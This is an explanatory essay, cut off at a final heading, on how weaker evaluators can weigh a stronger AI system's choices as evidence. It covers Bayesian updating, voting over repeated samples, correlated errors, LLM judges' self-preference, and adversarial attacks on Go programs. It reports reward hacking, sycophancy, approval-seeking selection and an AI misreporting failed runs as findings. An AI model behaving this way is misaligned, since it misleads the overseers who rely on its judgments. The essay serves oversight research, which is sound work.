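# Using a stronger system's choices as evidence to help weaker evaluators judge its outputs

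## The evaluator's problem and the evidence available

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or AI models acting for them, can supervise an AI system that is better at a task than they are. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. The term originally had a narrower meaning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), it referred to the problem of training an agent when nobody has time to look carefully at everything it does. A current research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones. It warns that the same techniques could raise risks if developers use them to build capabilities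 that humans can no longer monitor.

Suppose an evaluator, meaning whoever does the supervising, has two complete plans, A and B, for a problem it cannot solve, such as laying out a city's transit network. A more capable AI system (the stronger system) has looked at both and prefers A. Should the evaluator accept A?

The evaluator can check the plan directly by redoing the ridership estimates, tracing the routes, and working out whether the trains can keep to the timetable. The evaluator can also check it indirectly, by looking at something that tends to go along with a good plan. The system's preference for A is indirect evidence, but its value depends on why the system prefers A, which the evaluator doesn't know. The system may prefer A because B leaves the eastern suburbs without a usable line, or because it learned in training that evaluators like plans with tidy maps.

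### Why direct checking fails

The most obvious obstacle is that careful evaluation takes too long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can pass both checks by hiding the mess under the rug.

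This problem already arises with real AI systems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

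More time would not help an evaluator who lacks the knowledge to judge an output. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or say whether a car is driving well. Other tasks are "beyond human scale" because no single person can do them or take in enough information to judge how well someone else did. Their examples are economic policy, the security of a large computer network, and the design of a transit system.

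An evaluator can sometimes wait for the results. A person could judge an economic policy by watching growth for several years, as Christiano and colleagues concede, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. The transit evaluator faces a similar delay. A decade of ridership figures might settle whether A was the better plan, but the city has to start construction before then.

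A less obvious obstacle is that careful, well-informed judgment can still be wrong in a consistent direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. Most can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to specify what makes it one. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think that much of research is like this. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light to travel through, despite a lack of supporting evidence. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special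 relativity in 1905.

Physics recovered because physicists could keep running experiments. An evaluator who gets only one chance can't count on correcting mistakes this way, and polling more evaluators may not help either, since people tend to share the same biases. For such tasks, an evaluator's approval is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### When an answer is easier to check than to produce

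Some problems are easier to evaluate than this. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard different tasks are to do and to check. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve, but a completed grid is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as computing it, because the checker has to do the addition again. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

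Preparation can make a problem easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases save a reviewer from reading a program line by line. But somebody has to have the key or know enough to write the tests, and nobody does for A and B.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If this is right, systems will improve fastest on tasks where evaluators need the least help, and on the remaining tasks, training will often depend on someone's fallible judgment.

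### How a wrong verdict teaches wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this kind of training works. The developer has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them, and then updates the model to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the poorly rated ones less likely.

Ratings needn't be scores. In some domains people find it easier to say which of two outputs is better, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on such comparisons. Their evaluators watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, showing a simulated robot or a video game, and picked the clip they preferred. A separate model, the reward predictor, learned to give every clip a number r that would explain the picks, on the assumption that

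P(evaluator picks A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The formula gives A a 50% chance of winning the comparison if the two numbers are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 88% if A leads by 2. While the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward, the evaluators kept comparing new clips of its behaviour. They had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which made the method practical.

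Christiano and colleagues' method allows for careless mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. Even when one option's predicted reward r is far higher than the other's, the method therefore gives it only a 95% chance of being preferred. It has no comparable allowance for systematic mistakes. The reward predictor fits these mistakes as if they were the evaluator's preferences, and the agent learns from the resulting rewards.

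OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes an early case. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people comparing clips. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. They could do this because they already knew what a real grasp was, whereas the transit evaluator has no equivalent knowledge.

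The same thing has happened in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before launch, offline tests generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

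A system can also show behavior it learned from a mistaken reward in situations where nobody applied that reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. These mentions were fairly harmless and easy to spot once someone thought to search for the word, but a learned preference for transit plans that underestimate maintenance costs would be harmful and harder to spot.

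If the evaluator wrongly accepts A and that verdict is used in training, the system learns to produce more of whatever made A look good. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task any better.

### The informed oversight problem

An evaluator can have trouble judging an output even when it isn't the weaker party, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in describing what he called the informed oversight problem. Suppose an overseer wants to train an agent to produce original art. The agent submits a painting, which could be new or could be a close copy of an obscure work from its training. If the overseer has never seen that work, it can't tell from the canvas alone whether the painting is original, so it has to give an original and a copy the same reward. Being smarter than the agent doesn't help, because the overseer lacks the agent's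 information about how the painting was made.

The overseer can sometimes recover this information, because an agent that looks up pictures while it works may leave a record of which ones it looked up. There is no such record if the agent has absorbed the pictures into its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, states the problem more formally. An agent produces an output y whose true value is U(y), and the overseer gives it a reward R(y) as an estimate of that value. This works if R(y) is an efficient estimate relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict where the estimate is wrong. From the agent's point of view, maximising R is then the same as maximising U. But the agent may have had thoughts while choosing y that the overseer never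 had, so it can know things about U(y) that R(y) leaves out.

A Sudoku solution is normally easy to check, but it becomes harder to check if the agent hands over only part of it. The overseer then has to determine whether the fragment belongs to some complete, valid grid. It can solve the puzzle itself, but if there are many valid grids, most of its solutions won't match the fragment. Arbital's other example is a cat picture that must not contain a hidden message. The overseer can't tell which pictures contain a message, so it has to reward them all equally.

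Showing the overseer the agent's thinking along with its output would supply the missing information, but the overseer would have to understand how the agent's mind is structured. Arbital treats this as a reason to look for a more general solution.

A comment on the Arbital article distinguishes between the two examples. The Sudoku agent can justify itself by revealing the rest of the grid, and it is easy to reward it for doing so. The cat picture has no such short proof of innocence. The only possible proof is a proof of guilt, the hidden message, which somebody has to find. The commenter expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, which leaves the question of how to obtain the negative ones. Transit plans seem to fit this description. A single bridge too low for the trains would make plan A unworkable, and most people could confirm the problem once someone pointed it out,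 but no single fact could show that the whole plan is sound.

### What the stronger system can supply

The evaluator of A and B is worse off than Christiano's overseer because it lacks ability as well as information. But it can question the stronger system as often as its budget allows, and there is some evidence that this helps. Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and let them chat with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants outscored the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points and improved on their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The experiment was small, with results from eight people answering 100 questions each, but the participants had no special method. Bowman and colleagues mention that people in such a conversation can press the model on whether its statements are consistent and read several of its answers to the same question.

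The system's behaviour offers several kinds of evidence. The simplest is its choice of A over B, which is evidence that A is better if the system would have been less likely to choose A had A been the worse plan. The evaluator can ask the same question fifty times and count how often the system chooses A. It can ask separate questions about passenger numbers, train frequencies and running costs, then check whether the answers are consistent. It can measure predictability, meaning how well the system's verdicts on other plans help a model predict its verdict on A, and vice versa. It can use self-play, in which copies of the system carry both plans forward against each other's best responses until the results are easier to judge. It can also ask another copy of the system for criticism, which might reveal a flaw such as the low bridge. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge,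 and amplification, in which AI assistants answer the easier parts of a hard question, are better-known proposals that build on these ideas.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight protocols in production, so the evidence for them comes from experiments and theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the everyday case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It states its guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a properly performed check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs the check wrongly.

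Repeating a check can reduce the number of false claims accepted, but only if the checks' errors are independent, which is hard to verify. Suppose a check passes one false claim in five, and the evaluator makes no mistakes. Three independent checks would all pass the same false claim one time in 125. If all three fail on the same claims, the figure stays at one in five. Bowkis and colleagues raise this worry about evidence from AI systems in particular, because copies of a system share their weights, their training data and any resulting mistakes.

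## How much a single choice tells the evaluator

The evaluator of the two transit plans knows that the stronger system picked A. Bayes' rule converts that fact into a probability that A is the better plan:

odds after the choice = odds before the choice × P(picks A if A is better) / P(picks A if B is better)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the choice if A is better, divided by its probability if B is better.

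Suppose the system picks the better of two plans, A and B, 90% of the time. It picks A with probability 0.9 if A is better and 0.1 if B is better, so the likelihood ratio when it picks A is 0.9/0.1 = 9. An evaluator who started with no opinion moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance that A is better. An evaluator who had good reason to give A only a 10% chance moves from odds of 1 to 9 to even odds.

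This assumes that the system was selecting for quality. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that it picks whichever plan the evaluator will approve, and that approval always favours A because A has the tidier map. The probability of seeing it pick A then has two parts:

- If A is better: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95
- If B is better: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73. An evaluator who started at even odds would now put the probability that A is better at 63%. A more able system would barely improve on this. If it could identify the better plan every time, the ratio would be 1/0.5, or 2, and the probability would still reach only 67%.

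A pick of B would be far more informative. A system selecting for approval never picks B in this example, so a pick of B must come from a system selecting for quality. The probability of that pick is 0.45 if B is better and 0.05 if A is better, so the ratio is back to 9. An evaluator should therefore often give more weight to a choice it dislikes, unless the system might have a third reason for it, such as a learned preference for cheap-looking budgets.

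### What to ask before giving a choice weight

How much a single choice tells the evaluator depends on what the system was selecting for, how reliable it is on this kind of task, and what alternatives it had. The evaluator rarely knows any of these exactly. For example, a system that learned from people's approval may well select for approval, but its answers alone may not reveal this.

The evaluator has to estimate a system's reliability from its record on similar tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI graded leading models on its own staff's work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs returned no answer, then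 presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who had estimated its reliability from its coding would have trusted that finding too much. A high overall ranking doesn't guarantee reliability either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested on Epoch's work met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its general capabilities index.

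A likelihood ratio of 9 supports only the claim that A is better than B. If both plans include a bridge too low for the trains, the system can be right to prefer A and the city still shouldn't build A. The evaluator also needs to know how many plans the system considered, because if it picked A from hundreds, there is some reason to doubt A's score.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

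Suppose the system forecasts daily ridership for ten plans, each of which would actually carry 100,000 passengers, and recommends the one with the highest forecast. The forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10,000. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 115,000, and with a hundred plans it would average about 125,000. This happens even without cheating, because picking the highest forecast tends to select the one with the largest upward error. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

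When the plans really do differ, the evaluator can correct for the curse by moving each forecast back towards the average:

expected ridership = average + (V / (V + E)) × (forecast − average)

V is the variance of the plans' true ridership, and E is the variance of the forecasting errors. If the two are equal and the average is 100,000, the best estimate for a plan with a forecast of 120,000 is 110,000. When all the forecasts are equally noisy, this correction lowers the winner's score but leaves it in first place.

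When some forecasts are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change which plan ranks first. Suppose true ridership varies between plans around an average of 100,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000. The system forecasts 120,000 for an untried driverless line, with a typical error of 20,000, and 115,000 for an ordinary tram, with a typical error of 5,000. The correction shrinks the driverless line's lead over the average to a fifth of its size, giving an estimate of 104,000. It shrinks the tram's lead to four fifths, giving 112,000.

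The same thing can happen to the evaluator's own scores. If the system searches thousands of plans for the one the evaluator will rate highest, it will tend to find one whose faults the evaluator misses.

### The case for deferring

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for trusting some systems much further than this (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016). His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. If you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, he says you should conclude that X was worse than you thought or that Y was better, not that AlphaGo made a mistake. He compares people who think they can spot its errors to people who think they can see an exploitable pattern in the prices of S&P 500 companies.

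This argument relies on instrumental efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a system as instrumentally efficient relative to you, within some domain, if its strategy always serves its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Its strategy may still be far from perfect, but you can't think of a better one.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts two chess engines to show when the property holds. A 1985 engine might lose to a moderately strong amateur, and a person could notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. A surprising queen move could just reflect that habit. By 2015, an ordinary player could no longer detect such habits in an engine, and the best explanation for a surprising move was that it led to a win.

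Bayes' rule gives the same result as a limiting case. Suppose the evaluator has studied both plans and favours B, and its judgment in such cases is right 75% of the time. That is evidence of 3 to 1 for B. The system, which is right 90% of the time, picks A. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 9/3, or 3 to 1 for A. The evaluator should switch to A, though its own opinion lowers the probability that A is better from 90% to 75%. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, the combined odds are 333 to 1 for A, and the evaluator's opinion hardly matters.

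Few systems meet this standard, and whether one does depends on who is judging it. Arbital advises ordinary players to treat a modern chess program as efficient, but leaves open that a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. Outside very limited domains, no instrumentally efficient agents are known, according to Arbital. Corporations don't qualify despite their resources, because a company's share price often rises after it fires its chief executive or drops some other policy that investors had recognised as a mistake for years.

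In the comments on the Arbital article, one reader objects that discussions of superintelligence seldom depend on efficiency, since they usually concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways but not all. A reply defends the concept but concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs. This is a practical problem for the evaluator, because the stronger system may be much better at modelling ridership but no better at noticing that residents will block a demolition.

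Even a fully efficient system is efficient only with respect to its own preferences. If it chooses plans to win approval, efficiency means that the evaluator can't think of a plan that would win more approval than A, which is no reason to build A. This problem doesn't arise in chess because everybody knows that the engine chooses moves to win the game.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Go has the same advantage. AlphaGo's five-game match in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, was a public test of the argument. For a while, other professionals who analysed the first two games thought that Lee had been doing well before each game turned in AlphaGo's favour.

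Yudkowsky suspected that the professionals had misread the board. AlphaGo played to maximise its probability of winning, even if it won by only half a point, whereas human players generally try to build a visible lead in territory. A position could therefore look balanced to a professional while Lee's chances steadily shrank. If Yudkowsky was right, the apparent mistakes were good moves whose purpose the professionals couldn't see, sometimes even after the game.

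Yudkowsky wrote this after game 2 and posted it as AlphaGo was winning game 3. AlphaGo then made some strange moves and lost game 4. In an added note, Yudkowsky called the piece "at least partially invalidated" and said AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid. He still thought the original argument held for chess, where programs had been well past this stage for years.

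AlphaGo won the match four games to one, so a spectator who always deferred to it would have done well overall. But that spectator could not have told, as AlphaGo played, which of its odd moves were brilliant and which were bad. This matters more if an opponent can steer the program towards positions where it plays the bad ones.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access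 to the network's weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass.

Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

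They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a different exploit. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions (or "visits") per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

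The adversary loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges the rings. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance. The trick worked even when the bot began with nine extra stones, a handicap that would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone.

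KataGo's developer gave a likely explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on these attacks. Rings are rare when KataGo plays against itself, so it sees too few examples to learn them well. Rings also come in many kinds, and learning to handle one kind doesn't teach it enough about the others.

From December 2022, KataGo's training included some games that started from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary until Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences, and found attacks that beat all of them. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information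 from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program using a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

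These attacks all used rings. Another attacker used a different method to beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer found that changing the repetition rule didn't change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never matters, and the network had apparently not learned the case where it does.

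The defences did make attacks harder. A fresh attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so we can't tell from these results how well a current one would resist attack.

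Despite these results, a player who wants help with a normal game should still generally take AlphaGo's or KataGo's move over their own. Go players had used KataGo for analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaws before they did. But a likelihood ratio estimated from normal games does not apply to a position that someone has chosen because KataGo gets it wrong. The transit evaluator should worry about this if, for instance, a contractor submitted plan A after testing hundreds of drafts on the same AI system to see which ones it chose.

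### Preference for its own output, position and length

Even without an opponent, a language model may choose a text for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as having written it. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a résumé-screening experiment in which models consistently preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, even when the researchers controlled for quality. If the system wrote plan A and a human planner wrote plan B, the system's preference for A may be very weak evidence that A is better.

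Without such a control, a model's preference for its own work doesn't necessarily show bias, since that work may be better. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI-written reviews of research papers with reviews by well-paid human experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. An AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). Because the editors agreed with the AI judge, bias is a much less plausible explanation for its preference.

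Researchers can separate bias from quality by having different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with answers to medical questions, comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers had almost no effect on this bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges could see the names.

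Self-preference has several possible causes. A model may favour familiar text, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias. Some self-preference remained even among the texts most predictable to each judge, though it was slight on a health benchmark. Self-preference was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that a model regards a certain style as good and therefore both writes in it and rewards it.

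A reader commenting on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests a simpler mechanism. To judge an answer, a model in effect has to answer the question itself and compare the two answers. A copy of the model that wrote the answer is likely to make the same mistakes, so it will tend to approve them.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The bias can also matter in practice. In the résumé study's hiring simulations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants, according to Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated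 Resumes Over Human-Written Ones*.

The order of the options also affects a model's choice. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites several studies in which reordering the candidate answers alone changed which one a model chose. It also describes a preference for longer answers, even when the extra length adds no content. An evaluator can ask for plans of similar length, or at least notice when the winning plan is just the longer one.

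The effect of order is easier to deal with, and the arithmetic is the same as for approval. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system picks whichever plan comes first, and that it otherwise picks the better one 90% of the time. If A comes first and the system picks it, the likelihood ratio in favor of A being better is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73. If A comes second, its position can't explain the pick, and the ratio is 0.45/0.05, or 9. The evaluator should show the plans in both orders and give little weight to a preference that changes with the order.

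The evaluator can't swap authorship like this. If the system wrote A, it needs a judge that wrote neither plan and is preferably unrelated to the system. In the medical comparison, models favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own. A different developer's model may not be independent enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves.

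## Asking the same question many times

After the system picked A once, the evaluator put the probability that A is the better plan at only 63%, because the system might have been selecting for approval. The evaluator could then ask again. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a new run on the same question can reason differently and reach a different answer. The evaluator can collect K answers, take the most common one, and record the agreement rate, which is the share of the K answers that match it. If 43 of 50 runs pick A, the most common answer is A and the agreement rate is 86%.

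The method began under the name self-consistency, as a way to get better answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) had models write out their reasoning 40 times per problem and took a majority vote over the final answers. On a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The idea was that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. The method needs answers that the evaluator can match up, such as numbers or a choice between A and B, so it would be hard to use on fifty freely written transit plans, which would probably all be different.

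Each run also has to start from scratch. A shortcut that uses less compute is to interrupt a single run repeatedly, ask for its current answer each time, and stop once the answers agree. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tried this with a small reasoning model on competition maths. When three interruptions in a row first produced the same answer, that answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same runs were left to finish.

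Letting copies of a model confer causes a similar problem. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested three models on medical questions. After the copies exchanged views, agreement was high on almost every question and gave little indication of which answers were wrong, while accuracy did not improve. Agreement between independent runs was more informative.

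### When voting works

Voting works when the right answer is the one the system gives most often, even if that is less than half the time. For example, if the system is right 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a vote over 50 samples picks the right answer about nine times in ten.

Now suppose the system is still right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A vote over 50 samples is then right only about 35% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 samples about 4%, so the evaluator would do better to take a single sample.

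*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) describes voting as a mode amplifier. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges exponentially fast on the system's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. On the MATH-500 set of competition problems, wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of the problems for both models tested, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

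When a vote among a model's answers picks a wrong one, repeating the vote usually doesn't expose the mistake. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan workflows and examined the cases where a wrong plan outvoted a correct one. When Qwen3.5-9B repeated the procedure from scratch, the same wrong plan won again in 24 of 25 cases.

A rise in average accuracy can hide many of these failures. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples instead of taking one lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

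These results are compatible because the gains can be larger than the losses. Suppose voting takes the chance of success from 20% to 0% on ten questions and from 50% to 100% on five others. Voting hurts on two thirds of the questions, but the expected number of right answers rises from 4.5 to 5. This may satisfy someone with thousands of questions to answer, but the transit evaluator has only one and doesn't know which group it belongs to.

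### Why repeats are not independent witnesses

Fifty samples from one system are much weaker evidence than the separate opinions of 50 engineers, because the samples can all share the system's mistakes.

Statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size. Suppose that, across many questions, the errors of any two samples have correlation r. Then n samples carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

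n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If each sample is right with probability p, the average of n independent samples has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of samples has correlation r, each pair adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size. If r is 0.5, the effective sample size is 1.96 for 50 samples and stays below two even for a million.

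Repeated samples from one model can add very little information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. On most of its question sets, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for samples from different models. At a correlation of 0.9, 50 samples provide about as much information as 1.1 independent samples.

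Yet when the researchers measured each sample against the model's own average on that question, the correlation was close to zero. The samples were independent draws, but scattered around the same mistaken estimate. More samples show more precisely what the model tends to answer, but not how far that is from the truth.

### When unanimous answers should lower confidence

Shared errors limit how much repeats can add to the evaluator's confidence. If the system may have a hidden bias, repeats can even reduce it. In the earlier example, there was a 50% chance that the system always picks A to win approval, and otherwise it picks the better plan 90% of the time. If it picks A n times in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of A is

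(0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.5)

An evaluator who started at even odds would then believe the following:

| Picks of A in a row | Probability that A is better | Probability that the system selects for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 67% |
| 2 | 64% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 77% |
| 10 | 57% | 85% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.7% |

The second pick helps a little, because a system that selects for quality is unlikely to choose the worse plan twice. After that, consistency becomes suspicious. Even if A is better, a system selecting for quality would pick it ten times in a row only 35% of the time, whereas a system selecting for approval would always do so. Ten straight picks are therefore evidence that the system is selecting for approval, in which case its picks don't show which plan is better.

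This calculation assumes that when a system selects for quality, its errors are independent from one pick to the next, which is rarely true. If the system instead repeated its first pick every time, the probability would stay at 63% however often the evaluator asked. Real systems probably fall between these two cases.

The same assumption makes a mixed result seem like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the system picks A nine times and B once. The biased system never picks B, so these picks must come from a system selecting for quality. If its errors were independent, the odds in favour of A would be about 43 million to one. That figure is not credible, because a single misreading of the ridership data could produce all nine picks of A.

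*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how general the effect is. In one example, witnesses at a police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is badly run, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from even odds to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

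Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges, and in the line-up model 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above one half.

The transit evaluator can't remove this kind of bias by asking again in the same words. It has to change whatever might be causing it, for instance by having someone redraw both maps in the same style, and see whether the system still picks A.

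### How well agreement predicted correctness in 2026

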